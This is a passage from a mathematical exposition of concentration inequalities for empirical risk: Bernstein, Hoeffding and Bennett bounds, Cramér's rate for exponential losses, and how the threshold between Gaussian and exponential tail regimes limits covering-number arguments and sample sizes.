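This is the Bernstein form. For deviations t well below v/c, the term ct is small compared with v, and the tail is close to Gaussian with variance v. Well above v/c, ct dominates and the exponent approaches −nt/(2c). With v = ν² and c = b, the formula covers every sub-exponential loss.

The λ above is convenient but not quite optimal. Minimising the exponent exactly gives −n(v/c²)(1 + u − √(1 + 2u)) with u = ct/v. Setting this equal to −log(1/δ) and solving for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

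R_n − R ≤ √( 2v log(1/δ) / n ) + c log(1/δ) / n

If we solve the simpler Bernstein form for t instead, the linear term comes out up to twice as large.

The inversion holds for every δ. The first term is larger while log(1/δ) is below 2nv/c². Beyond that, the second term is larger and grows in proportion to log(1/δ), as it must in the exponential regime. The table shows both bounds for the exponential loss, which has v = c = 1, with n = 1,000. The square-root column continues the Gaussian formula past the threshold, where the proof no longer supports it.

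| δ | Best allowed λ | Square-root formula | Two-regime bound | Bernstein form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| exp(−250) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.50 | 1.36 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.50 | 3.03 | 9.21 | 4.45 |

The linear term contributes 0.003 to the Bernstein form at δ = 0.05 and 2.30 of the 4.45 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The Bernstein form is smaller than the two-regime bound in every row, partly because its v is the true variance, 1, whereas ν² is 2. In the last two rows, part of the gap comes from rounding the two-regime exponent to −t/2b. Using the exact exponent at λ = 1/b lowers the two-regime figures in those rows to 1.42 and 5.11.

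Several of these statements are called "Bernstein's inequality". *High-Dimensional Statistics* uses the name for the two-regime bound but notes that it usually refers to a slightly more precise result. *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) also uses it for a bound with a Gaussian tail and an exponential tail, and remarks that the Gaussian part may be surprising, since one would expect variables with exponential tails to give only an exponential tail. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) starts from Bernstein's moment condition and derives versions for bounded variables and for variables with P(|X| ≥ s) ≤ Φ exp(−ξs) as corollaries.

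The last version needs only a bound on the tail, but it gives a looser deviation bound. Integrating the tail gives E|X|ᵏ ≤ Φ k!/ξᵏ, which is the moment condition with v = 2Φ/ξ² and c = 1/ξ. For the centred exponential loss, ξ = 1 works with Φ ≈ 1.05, so v is about 2.1, twice the true variance. This raises the permitted deviation from 0.08 to 0.115 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

*The Bernstein-Orlicz norm and deviation inequalities* (2011) defines a norm that combines Gaussian and exponential tails. The ψ₁ norm measures a variable against exp(z), while the Bernstein–Orlicz norm uses a function that behaves like exp(z²) when Lz is small and like exp(2z/L) when Lz is large. The constant L sets how far the Gaussian part extends. Matching these two limits to the Bernstein form for an average of n losses gives L = c√(2/(nv)). A single number such as the ψ₁ norm does not capture how L shrinks as n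 grows, so a norm bound on the average alone loses the Gaussian regime.

### Losses with an upper limit

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M and has variance σ². Then |X| ≤ M, so E|X|ᵏ ≤ Mᵏ⁻²σ² for k ≥ 2, and since k! is at least 2 · 3ᵏ⁻², the power series for E exp(λX) gives the sub-gamma condition with v = σ² and c = M/3. The result is Bernstein's inequality for bounded losses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

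R ≤ R_n + √( 2σ² log(1/δ) / n ) + M log(1/δ) / (3n)

Hoeffding's inequality has M²/4 in place of σ² and no linear term. A loss confined to [0, M] has variance at most M²/4, and reaches this maximum only if it takes the values 0 and M with equal probability. De Lima introduces sub-exponential variables because his Hoeffding-type bound for the number of successes in n trials does not depend on the probability of success.

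A classifier that errs on 1% of examples, with a loss of 1 for each error, has M = 1 and σ² = 0.0099. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the deviation by 0.039, almost four times the risk, and Bernstein's bounds it by 0.0087. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the bounds are 0.083 and 0.021.

The linear term eventually cancels this advantage. Comparing the two formulas shows that Hoeffding's deviation is the smaller one once

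log(1/δ)/n > (9/2)(1 − 2σ/M)²

For the classifier with a 1% error rate, Hoeffding's bound is smaller than Bernstein's only when log(1/δ) is above 2.9n, where both bounds exceed 1 and are vacuous. For a 10% error rate the switch comes at 0.72n, where both bounds permit a deviation of 0.6. At a 50% error rate the threshold is zero, so Hoeffding's inequality is always at least as good. Zhang and Chen reach the same conclusion for confidence intervals: Bernstein's are shorter when the variance is small and n is large, and Hoeffding's are shorter when the variance is at its maximum. A bounded loss acquires a threshold only when we replace its range by its variance. Since both inequalities are true, we can use whichever gives the smaller deviation.

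George Bennett's inequality of 1962 is stronger than Bernstein's for bounded losses. It comes from an intermediate step in the proof that Bandeira and colleagues give, in which the exponent for an average is

n( −λt + (σ²/M²)(exp(λM) − 1 − λM) )

Bennett's inequality comes from minimising this expression directly, without first simplifying it to the sub-gamma form. For the classifier with a true error rate of 1%, the probability that 1,000 examples show an error rate of at least 11% is at most exp(−20) by Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−116) by Bernstein's and exp(−165) by Bennett's. Bennett's bound improves on Bernstein's by a logarithmic factor in the exponent at large deviations, and the two are nearly equal at small ones.

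Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities both involve the variance, which the modeller doesn't know. For a loss between 0 and 1, *Basic Probability Inequalities for Sums of Independent Random Variables* bounds the variance by R(1 − R), and so by R. Replacing σ² with R gives an inequality with R on both sides, which we can solve as a quadratic in √R. If a classifier fixed in advance makes no errors on 1,000 examples, then at δ = 0.05 this method bounds its error rate at 0.8%, compared with 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality. The exact bound is 0.3%, the error rate at which 1,000 correct predictions have probability 0.05.

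The other option is to estimate the variance from the same sample. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study a procedure that tunes the size of prediction sets by choosing one of m candidate settings, aiming to keep the expected loss below a target. Their guarantee allows the expected loss to exceed the target by a term based on Hoeffding's inequality. For m = 100, n = 10,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, this term is 0.0178. They note that it is conservative when the loss has low variance, and they derive tighter corrections from the empirical variance. Most of the 0.0178 comes from √(log(2m)/(2n)), which is 0.0163. The corresponding Bernstein expression is 0.0034 for a loss with the 1% classifier's variance.

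## Is the threshold a fact about the loss or an artefact of the proof?

In the two-regime bound, the tail exponent grows quadratically for small deviations and linearly for large ones, with the change at t = ν²/b. For the exponential loss, this change is a real feature of the tail, but the threshold in the bound depends on which valid pair (ν, b) we use.

### The location depends on the pair

The centred exponential loss with mean 1 has log E exp(λX) = −λ − log(1 − λ), a function that *Concentration of norms of random vectors with independent $p$-sub-exponential coordinates* (2019) uses in a worked example. For a given b, the smallest valid ν² is the largest value of 2(−λ − log(1 − λ))/λ² over |λ| ≤ 1/b. This ratio increases with λ, so the largest value is at λ = 1/b:

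ν² = 2b²( −1/b − log(1 − 1/b) )

With b = 2, this gives ν² ≈ 1.55 and a threshold of 0.77. The earlier ν² = 2 was valid but larger than necessary. With b = 1.1, ν² rises to about 3.60 and the threshold to about 3.28. The threshold grows without limit as b falls towards 1 and shrinks like 1/b for large b, so every positive number is the threshold of some valid pair.

The table gives the exponent per example, which is the number that multiplies −n in the bound. Above each threshold, this is the exact exponent at λ = 1/b, not rounded to t/2b.

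| Pair | Threshold | Exponent at t = 0.1 | Exponent at t = 1 | Exponent at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10, ν² = 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.0047 | 0.095 | 0.99 |
| b = 2, ν² = 1.55 | 0.77 | 0.0032 | 0.307 | 4.81 |
| b = 1.1, ν² = 3.60 | 3.28 | 0.0014 | 0.139 | 7.60 |
| True rate | none | 0.0047 | 0.307 | 7.60 |

A higher threshold does not make a better bound. The pair with b = 1.1 stays in the Gaussian regime up to 3.28 only because its variance proxy is 3.6 times the true variance, and at t = 0.1 its exponent is less than a third of the true exponent. Each pair gives the exact exponent at only one deviation, t = 1/(b − 1), which is 0.11, 1 and 10 for the three rows. Since all the pairs are valid, we can use the best one for each deviation.

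A pair (ν², b) can also imply a threshold where the tail does not change. A standard normal variable satisfies the definition with ν² = 1 and b = 2, which puts the threshold at 0.5, yet the average of n independent such variables has a Gaussian tail at every t. The pair gives only an upper bound on the tail, so it does not determine whether the tail's decay actually changes at the threshold.

### Cramér's rate for the exponential loss

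The last row of the table comes from Cramér's theorem, an asymptotic result that Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *On the Non-asymptotic and Sharp Lower Tail Bounds of Random Variables*, list among the earlier work on lower bounds. For independent losses with the same distribution, as n grows,

−(1/n) log P( R_n − R ≥ t ) → I(t), where I(t) is the largest value of λt − log E exp(λX) over λ ≥ 0

The Chernoff method gives the same expression as an upper bound, so with the exact MGF it loses nothing in the exponent. For the exponential loss, the derivative of λt + λ + log(1 − λ) is zero at λ = t/(1 + t), and substituting this value gives

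I(t) = t − log(1 + t)

Near zero, the rate I(t) = t − log(1 + t) expands as t²/2 − t³/3 + …, and its leading term is the exponent of a normal variable with the loss's true variance of 1. For large t the logarithm is negligible and the rate grows like t. At t = 0.1 the rate is 0.0047, against 0.0050 for the normal variable, and at t = 10 it is 7.6 against 50. The change is gradual, because the slope of I is t/(1 + t), which passes one half at t = 1 and approaches 1 without reaching it. The true tail therefore has two regimes but no exact threshold between them.

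Cramér's theorem is a statement about the limit, but for this loss there are also close bounds at every n. Janson (2017), in *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables*, proves that the tail probability is at most exp(−nI(t))/(1 + t). Jin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Asymptotically Tight Tail Bounds*, find a lower bound by treating the n losses as waiting times between random events that occur at rate 1. The sum of the losses is at least n(1 + t) exactly when fewer than n events occur by time n(1 + t), and the number of events by then has a Poisson distribution. Keeping only the probability of exactly n − 1 events, and approximating n! by Stirling's formula, we get

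P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≥ exp(−nI(t)) / ( (1 + t) √(2πn) exp(1/(12n)) )

The theorem omits the factor 1 + t. Without that factor, the lower bound is false at n = 1 and t = 1, where it gives 0.27 but the true probability is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √(2πn). At n = 1,000 this factor is 79, which changes the exponent by 4.4, compared with nI(1) = 307.

The regression loss behaves the same way. For a model with risk R, the loss is R times the square of a standard normal variable, and the same calculation gives the rate ½( t/R − log(1 + t/R) ). This rate is quadratic when the deviation t is small compared with R and linear when it is large.

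### What one large loss can do

The linear regime exists because a single large loss can raise the average. If one loss exceeds its mean by nt and the sum of the others is at least its mean, the average exceeds the risk by at least t. An exponential loss exceeds its mean by nt with probability exp(−1 − nt), so the probability of a deviation t cannot be much smaller than exp(−nt).

Li and Tkocz (2021), in *Tail bounds for sums of independent two-sided exponential random variables*, make this precise with an argument that they adapt from Janson. An exponential loss satisfies P(loss ≥ u + v) ≥ exp(−v) P(loss ≥ u) for every u and every v ≥ 0. Hold n − 1 of the losses fixed, apply this inequality to the remaining one with v = ns, and then average over the fixed ones. The result is

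P( R_n − R ≥ t + s ) ≥ exp(−ns) P( R_n − R ≥ t )

Whatever the deviation of the average, a single loss can increase it by a further s, and this lowers the probability by a factor of at most exp(ns). The exponent per example therefore cannot keep rising with a slope above 1. The Gaussian exponent t²/(2ν²) has slope t/ν², which is also the best λ in the Chernoff proof. This slope reaches 1 at t = ν², which is the threshold ν²/b with b at its lower limit of 1. The restriction on λ in the proof and the effect of one large loss on the average thus impose the same limit.

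Li and Tkocz also show that an average of exponential losses is at least its mean with probability at least 1/22.7. Taking t = 0 as the starting point gives

P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≥ exp(−nt)/22.7

For any fixed ν², the formula exp(−nt²/2ν²) is smaller than the actual probability of a deviation of size t for the exponential loss once t is a little more than 2ν². So no choice of ν² makes the square-root bound true for every deviation of this loss.

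The same reasoning answers the question for the rare loss, which is zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise exponential with mean 10. Its pair (ν², b) = (4, 20) gave a threshold of 0.2. With n = 1,000 and t = 1, the Gaussian formula gives exp(−125), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. But a single loss of 1,100 brings the average to at least 1.1, which is 1 above the risk, and the probability that at least one of the 1,000 losses is that large is about 10 exp(−110), or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The formula's value is therefore too small by a factor of at least 30 million.

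When the examples have different distributions, the one with the slowest decay dominates the probability of large deviations. In the earlier case of 999 exponential losses with mean 1 and one with mean 50, the average exceeds its expected value by 0.5 with probability at least exp(−10)/22.7 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶, by the general form of Li and Tkocz's bound. If all 1,000 losses had mean 1, this probability would be below exp(−94).

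A single large loss can always cause a large deviation, but with exponential tails it is not the usual cause. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) explains that when the MGF exists, a large sum typically arises because the distribution of every term shifts, and no term becomes much larger than the others. For exponential losses, each loss's share of the total is independent of the total, so a sample of 1,000 whose average is 2 looks like an ordinary sample with every loss doubled. Its largest loss is about 15 on average. One loss alone would have to be about 1,000 to produce the same average. The two routes have exponents of roughly 307 and 1,000, so the first is far more likely at this deviation. The exponents differ by n log(1 + t), which becomes negligible compared with nt as t grows.

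When tails are heavier than exponential, a single very large loss usually accounts for the whole excess. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) considers this case, with tails that decay like exp(−t^α) for α below 1. At the endpoint, α = 1, the tail is exponential and Cramér's classical theorem applies.

### Lower bounds for other losses

Zhang and Zhou prove lower bounds that do not depend on special properties of the exponential distribution. For large deviations they also use one large loss, but they require it to exceed its mean by 2nt while the other losses together fall no more than nt below their total mean. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the second has probability close to 1. Requiring 2nt instead of nt weakens the bound by up to a factor of two in the exponent, but the argument works for any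 sub-exponential loss whose upper tail is at least as heavy as some exponential.

For small deviations they apply the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability that a non-negative variable reaches a given fraction of its mean. Applied to the exponential of λ times the sum, it yields a lower bound on the tail with a quadratic exponent. Together the two arguments show that the two-regime bound is tight up to constants in the exponent. The true exponent lies between two constant multiples of a quadratic function below a certain deviation, and between two constant multiples of a linear function above it.

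These constants are unspecified, so the theorem confirms the shape but doesn't show where the change occurs. For the exponential loss, we can compute them from Cramér's rate, t − log(1 + t). The ratio of this rate to the smaller of t and t² is between 0.307 and 1, and is lowest at t = 1.

A second tool in the paper is a reverse Chernoff bound. Its proof splits E exp(λX) into the contributions from values below x, between x and δx, and above δx, for some δ > 1. Chernoff-type inequalities bound the first and last contributions from above, so the middle one must make up the rest. Since exp(λX) is at most exp(λδx) in the middle range, this gives a lower bound on the probability that X falls there. Zhang and Zhou use this for binomial and Poisson variables, where the Paley–Zygmund argument is awkward.

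Suppose that N models had separate, independent samples, each with n losses equal to squares of standard normal variables. The expected value of the largest gap R_n − R would then be of order √(log N / n) or log N / n, whichever is larger. The second term is larger once log N exceeds n, so for independent gaps no better proof could extend the square-root rate to all N. Models that share a sample have dependent gaps, and the largest can be much smaller.

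### Why the true variance and the ψ₁ norm are not enough

For the rare loss, a bound based on the ψ₁ norm alone replaced a variance of 2 with a ν² of about 200. A natural repair is to put the true variance σ² in the square-root term and the norm in the linear term. For a sum of n independent centred losses, this would mean that for some absolute constant K and every s ≥ 0,

P( |X₁ + … + Xₙ| ≥ K( σ√(ns) + s‖X‖ ) ) ≤ K exp(−s)

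where ‖X‖ is the ψ₁ norm. Adamczak (2008), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, gives a simple variable for which this is false.

Let X equal r or −r, with equal chances, on an event of total probability exp(−r), and zero otherwise. Then E exp(|X|) = exp(r)exp(−r) + 1 − exp(−r), which is less than 2, so the ψ₁ norm is at most 1 however large r is. The variance σ² is r² exp(−r). Take n ≈ exp(r)/r², so that the sum has variance nσ² ≈ 1. If s = r/(2K) and r is large, then K(√s + s) is at most r. The proposed inequality then implies that the sum reaches r in absolute value with probability at most K exp(−r/(2K)).

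The true probability is much larger. The expected number of non-zero terms is n exp(−r) ≈ 1/r², so exactly one term is non-zero with probability close to 1/r², and the sum is then r or −r. Since 1/r² shrinks more slowly than any exponential in r, the inequality fails for any constant K once r is large enough.

For example, when r = 20, n is about 1.2 million and the true probability is about 1/400, whereas the Bernstein form with v = σ² and c = 1 would give exp(−9.5), or 7 × 10⁻⁵. When r = 40, the true probability is about 1/1,600 and the same formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁹.

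A bound that uses only σ, the norm and n needs a larger linear term. In the example, log n is close to r, so the one non-zero term is about log n times the norm. Adamczak notes that multiplying the linear term by (log n)^β is not enough for any β below 1. A factor of log n suffices, which follows from his theorem on suprema, which uses the norm of the largest of the n losses, and an inequality of Gilles Pisier's that bounds this norm by a constant times log n times the norm of one loss.

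Shen and Lv (2026), in *Sharp Concentration Inequalities*, compare Adamczak's result with one by Vladimir Koltchinskii, which multiplies the norm by log(2‖X‖/σ) instead of log n. They describe the two as complementary, since either can be sharper. For Adamczak's variable with r = 20, Koltchinskii's factor is 7.7 and log n is 14.0. For the exponential loss it is 1.1 at every sample size, so the factor of log n comes from covering all losses at once, and not every loss requires it. Shen and Lv's own bound has a Gaussian exponent with the true variance for t up to a constant times σ²/(‖X‖ log(2‖X‖/σ)). Once t reaches σ, it has a linear exponent with the norm and no logarithm. Adamczak's deviation, t = r/n, falls between these two ranges, where their bound interpolates.

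Light tails do not remove the restriction. *Modified log-Sobolev inequalities and two-level concentration* (2019) points out that a Gaussian tail bound with the variance of the sum cannot hold for all deviations t, even for sub-Gaussian variables. For unit-variance variables, it obtains such a bound for deviations of the sum up to at least order n/log n, or order 1/log n for the average.

In the example, the smallest valid ν² falls as the scale b grows. With r = 20, the variance is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. At b = 1, the smallest valid ν² is 0.81, about a million times the variance. At b = 4 it is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, and it comes within 10% of the variance only at b = 20. A ν² close to the variance therefore requires a scale close to r, the size of the rare value, even though the norm is 1.

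### Bounded losses and Bennett's inequality

When the loss lies between 0 and M, no single loss can move the average by more than M/n. A deviation t then needs at least nt/M unusually large losses, and the tail decays faster than an exponential. Bennett's inequality captures this. The exponent that the previous section gave for it is valid for every λ ≥ 0, so nothing stops us from choosing the best one, λ = (1/M) log(1 + Mt/σ²). Substituting it gives

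P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −n(σ²/M²) h(Mt/σ²) ), where h(u) = (1 + u) log(1 + u) − u

For small u, h(u) is about u²/2, so the bound is Gaussian with the true variance. For large u, h(u) grows like u log u. The slope of the exponent, which is again the best λ, keeps growing with t, but only logarithmically. For a normal variable the slope grows in proportion to t, and for the exponential loss it never exceeds 1.

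The lecture notes *Talagrand's concentration inequality for the suprema of the empirical process* trace the form of Bennett's inequality to the Poisson distribution. The MGF used in the proof is that of M times a centred Poisson variable with mean σ²/M², so the inequality bounds the tail of the average as if large losses arrived like Poisson events. The notes also derive a slightly weaker inequality due to Yuri Prokhorov, with exponent −(3nt/4M) log(1 + 2Mt/(3σ²)), and then Bernstein's, which replaces the Poisson regime with a less precise exponential one. For bounded losses, the linear regime in Bernstein's inequality is therefore an artefact of simplifying the exponent.

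The departure from the Gaussian tail with the true variance is still real. For the classifier with a 1% error rate, a Gaussian tail with its variance of 0.0099 would put the probability of at least 110 errors in 1,000 examples at exp(−505). The binomial versions of Chernoff's bound and its reverse, which Zhang and Zhou quote, place the true probability between exp(−176) and exp(−169). Prokhorov's inequality gives exp(−153), between the previous section's exp(−165) for Bennett's and exp(−116) for Bernstein's.

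Bennett's inequality also applies to Adamczak's variable, which never exceeds r. With M = r and the same n, it bounds the probability that the sum reaches r by about e/r², and the true probability is about 1/(2r²). The bound has the right dependence on r because it uses the largest possible loss instead of the ψ₁ norm.

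## How large a cover can a sample of a given size support?

A covering argument needs the deviation bound to hold at all N models in the cover. If the whole cover may fail with probability δ, and the empirical risk can be too high or too low, each model has δ/2N to spend on each direction. Setting exp(−nt²/2ν²) equal to δ/2N gives the square-root bound for the cover:

t = ν √( 2 log(2N/δ) / n )

The two-regime bound guarantees this only if t is at most the threshold ν²/b. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample-size condition:

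n ≥ 2 (b/ν)² log(2N/δ)

With fewer examples the exponential regime applies, and the permitted deviation is

t = 2b log(2N/δ) / n

which is of order b log N / n. Keeping the exact exponent at λ = 1/b, instead of rounding it to t/2b, gives b log(2N/δ)/n + ν²/2b, which is up to twice as good.

A sample of size n therefore supports a cover of size N, with log N up to nν²/(2b²) − log(2/δ). The cover can grow exponentially with n. But log N is proportional to the number of parameters d, so d can grow only in proportion to n.

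The condition can also start from the accuracy we want. *Dynamic estimation of slowly varying sequences* (2026) gives separate requirements on the variance and scale parameters of a sub-exponential variable for a chosen error and failure probability. For an average of n losses and a cover of N models, they become

n ≥ 2 log(2N/δ) · max( ν²/t², b/t )

The two terms in the maximum are equal at t = ν²/b. The condition rules out the mistake of using only the first term for a smaller sample.

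Theorems in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that minimises an expected cost, have long included this restriction. Shapiro (2008), in *Some recent developments in stochastic programming*, credits the version for a finite set of candidates to a 2001 paper by Kleywegt, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello. That theorem bounds the probability that a candidate whose expected cost is more than ε above the optimum has an average cost on the sample within δ of the sample minimum (this δ is a tolerance, not a confidence level). For this to happen, the difference between the average costs of that candidate and an optimal one must differ from its expected value by at least ε − δ. The theorem covers only values of ε − δ up to aσ², where σ² is the variance parameter and a is the largest λ allowed. With a = 1/b, this limit is the threshold σ²/b.

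Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, gives a similar estimate, but with 3 times the true variance in place of 2ν² and no upper limit on ε. For an exponential variable with mean 1, the estimated exponent is t²/3, which exceeds the true rate t − log(1 + t) when t is above about 0.79, so the upper limit on ε is necessary.

We can avoid checking a condition by replacing δ with δ/N in the Bernstein form. *Weighted persistence intensity regression* (2026) does this for bounded variables, and its bound has a square-root term and a linear term at every N.

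### Forty-six parameters

Suppose that every model in a class with d parameters has an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1, that the parameters lie in the unit ball, and that n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The smallest cover at radius ε = 0.01 has at most 201ᵈ members, so log N is at most 5.30d. With ν² = 2 and b = 2, the condition is n ≥ 4 log(2N/δ), so log N can be at most about 246, which allows 46 parameters. Even if the smallest cover had only 100ᵈ members, the lower bound on its size, the sample would support at most 53 parameters.

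The table compares the square-root formula, continued past the threshold, with the deviation from Cramér's rate and with the two-regime bound.

| Parameters d | log(2N/δ) | Square-root formula | Cramér's rate | Two-regime bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 46 | 248 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1,064 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 4.26 |
| 1,000 | 5,307 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 21 |

With 1,000 parameters, the square-root formula gives 4.6, while the risk is 1. All three figures in that row are vacuous, and the square-root figure is the only one that is not a valid bound. The formula implies that a given model's empirical risk exceeds its risk by 4.6 with probability at most exp(−5307), but the lower bound in the previous section shows that this probability is above exp(−2890). The formula therefore understates the possible error, whereas a loose bound would overstate it. Any proof that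 uses the formula here has a gap, even if its conclusion is true.

Between 47 and about 123 parameters, the formula is correct for this loss, although the two-regime proof doesn't establish it. Because ν² = 2 is twice the true variance, the formula is still larger than the deviation from Cramér's rate. Beyond about 123 parameters, the formula is false.

The confidence level is not responsible, because the same restriction appears when we bound the expected value of the largest gap. *On Approximations of the PSD Cone* (2021) proves the general lemma. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, which leads to

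E( largest gap ) ≤ log N / (nλ) + λν²/2 for 0 < λ ≤ 1/b

The best λ is √(2 log N / n)/ν, which gives the square-root rate as long as it is at most 1/b. For the 1,000-parameter class, this formula gives 2.3, but λ can be at most 0.5. The bound at λ = 0.5 is 11.1.

### Models with independent losses

The union bound is nearly tight when the models' losses are independent, even though it adds up the failure probabilities as if failures never coincided. Kakade notes in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities* that if the probabilities of independent events sum to a small s, the probability that at least one happens is at least s − s²/2. At s = 0.05, the union bound therefore exceeds the true probability by at most 0.00125, which is 2.5% of the bound.

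Suppose each example now has a separate, independent exponential loss for each of N = 201¹⁰⁰⁰ models. By the same lower bound as before, the probability that a given model's empirical risk is at least 7.4 above its risk is at least exp(−5278). The expected number of such models is then at least exp(25), so at least one almost certainly exists. The largest gap is about 7.4, so the square-root formula's bound of 4.6 fails on practically every sample.

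Aldirawi and colleagues work out an exact case with binary losses. Their procedure for tuning prediction sets chooses the first candidate whose empirical risk, slightly adjusted, is below a target. Suppose that m unsafe candidates have losses of 0 or 1 with mean p, above the target α, and that a final safe candidate always has loss 0. The losses are independent across candidates. If q is the probability that one unsafe candidate looks safe on the sample, the expected loss of the chosen candidate is

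p (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)

Take p = 0.2, α = 0.1 and n = 100, so that q is about 0.0023. The expected loss is 0.005 with 10 unsafe candidates, 0.04 with 100, and 0.18 with 1,000, which is almost twice the target. With n = 1,000, the expected loss would exceed the target only with more than 10¹⁶ candidates. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for some distributions the excess over the target is at least of order √(log m / n) when log m is at most n, so no proof can remove this procedure's dependence on the number of candidates.

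In a real class the losses are not independent, because all the models see the same examples. Kakade's extreme case is N identical events, where the union bound is N times too large. The regression example lies in between. Take w₀ = 0, so that y is pure noise, and let w range over the unit ball. The gap at w is then

w·(S − I)w − 2w·g + (average squared noise − 1)

where S is the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the sample, I is the identity matrix and g is the average of x times the noise. The largest eigenvalue of S is close to (1 + √(d/n))² for large n and d. Choosing w along its eigenvector, with the sign that makes the middle term positive, gives a gap of at least about

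2√(d/n) + d/n

At d = n = 1,000 this is 3, and the middle term can add at most about 2. The worst models in this ball have risk 2, so ν = 4 and b = 8. For the cover at radius 0.01, the square-root formula gives 13 and the two-regime bound gives 85. The square-root formula is unproved here, but its value is larger than the true gap.

The square-root formula still fails if d is large enough, because the true gap has a term linear in d/n. At d = 200n the gap is at least about 228, while the formula gives 184. The linear regime is therefore a property of squared error over a ball of weights, although the union bound greatly exaggerates its size.

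### Where the threshold costs something

For the exponential loss, a sample too small for the Gaussian regime is also too small for a useful bound. At 46 parameters the bound already allows a deviation of 1.00, equal to the risk. To keep the deviation to half the risk, the sample can support only 11 parameters, well inside the Gaussian regime. The same is true of other losses with ν close to b, because the deviation at the threshold is then about ν, and for the losses so far ν is about as large as the risk or larger. The deviation at the threshold equals the risk for the regression loss. For a correct model's log-loss over 50,000 outcomes it is 21.6, while the risk is at most 10.8. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) uses a single parameter for variance and scale when it bounds the second derivatives of the empirical risk over a cover. It keeps both the square-root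 and linear terms, which cross, up to constants, where log N equals n.

The threshold matters when b is much larger than ν and the risk is much larger than ν²/b. If a loss is usually zero and occasionally exponential, b can be many times larger than ν, but the threshold is always twice the risk, so the bound becomes vacuous before it reaches the threshold. Both conditions hold for a loss that is exactly 1 on 99% of examples and 1 plus an exponential variable with mean 0.5 on the rest. Its risk is 1.005, with ν = 0.1, b = 1 and a threshold of 0.01.

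Let log(2N/δ) = 1,004, which corresponds to a cover at radius 0.01 for about 189 parameters. The condition then requires n ≥ 200,800. The table covers smaller samples, and its third column uses Cramér's rate to estimate the largest gap for N models with independent losses.

| n | Square-root formula | Largest gap, independent models | Valid bound, exact exponent | Valid bound, rounded exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
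| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 200,800 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

At n = 20,000 the square-root formula gives an error of 3% of the risk. The two-regime bound gives 10%, or 5.5% with the exact exponent, and independent models would reach 4.7%. All four values would be informative as bounds, but the 3% bound is invalid. The affected sample sizes run from about 1,000, where the valid bound equals the risk, to 200,800. In general the range runs from log N to (b/ν)² log N, up to a constant factor, so it is wide only if b/ν is large.

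Planning a sample size from the formula has the same problem. For an error of 0.03, the formula gives about 22,000 examples, but the exact exponent requires 40,000 and the rounded one 67,000.

A small ν relative to b is common when the loss measures how much worse one model is than another, because similar models have similar losses on most examples. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) studies sequential decisions where this excess loss is bounded and its variance is at most a constant times its mean. The paper covers the set of excess losses at radius 1/n, so replacing a loss with its nearest element in the cover changes a sum of n losses by at most 1. The permitted total excess after t rounds is a constant plus a multiple of log N, so the error per round is of order log N / t. This is the linear term, which remains once the variance of good models has become small,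 and for large t it is far below √(log N / t).

### From the cover to the whole class

The bound at the N models must still extend to all the others. For the capped regression loss, a fixed constant L limited how fast the loss could change with w. For squared error without a cap no such constant exists, because a single example with large inputs can make the loss as steep as one likes. Suppose instead that each example z has its own constant κ(z), so that

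| loss(w, z) − loss(v, z) | ≤ κ(z) ‖w − v‖

Averaging over the sample and taking expectations shows that moving from w to the nearest member v of the cover, at distance at most ε, changes R_n by at most ε times the sample average of κ and changes R by at most ε times its expected value. Therefore

gap at w ≤ gap at v + ε ( average of κ + Eκ )

The average of κ is random, so it needs its own concentration bound. Since it does not depend on w, it only has to be small with probability 1 − δ/2, and the union bound over the cover does not divide this δ/2.

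In the regression example, the difference between two losses factorises, and for w, v and w₀ in the unit ball it is at most

‖w − v‖ · ‖x‖ · (2|noise| + 4‖x‖) ≤ ‖w − v‖ · (5‖x‖² + noise²)

so we can take κ = 5‖x‖² + noise². With d = 10 its mean is 51. It is a weighted sum of independent squares of normal variables, so its variance parameters add up to 1,004 and its scale is 20. At n = 1,000, the average of κ is at most 53.7 with probability 97.5%. The deviation of 2.7 is far below this variable's own threshold of 50.

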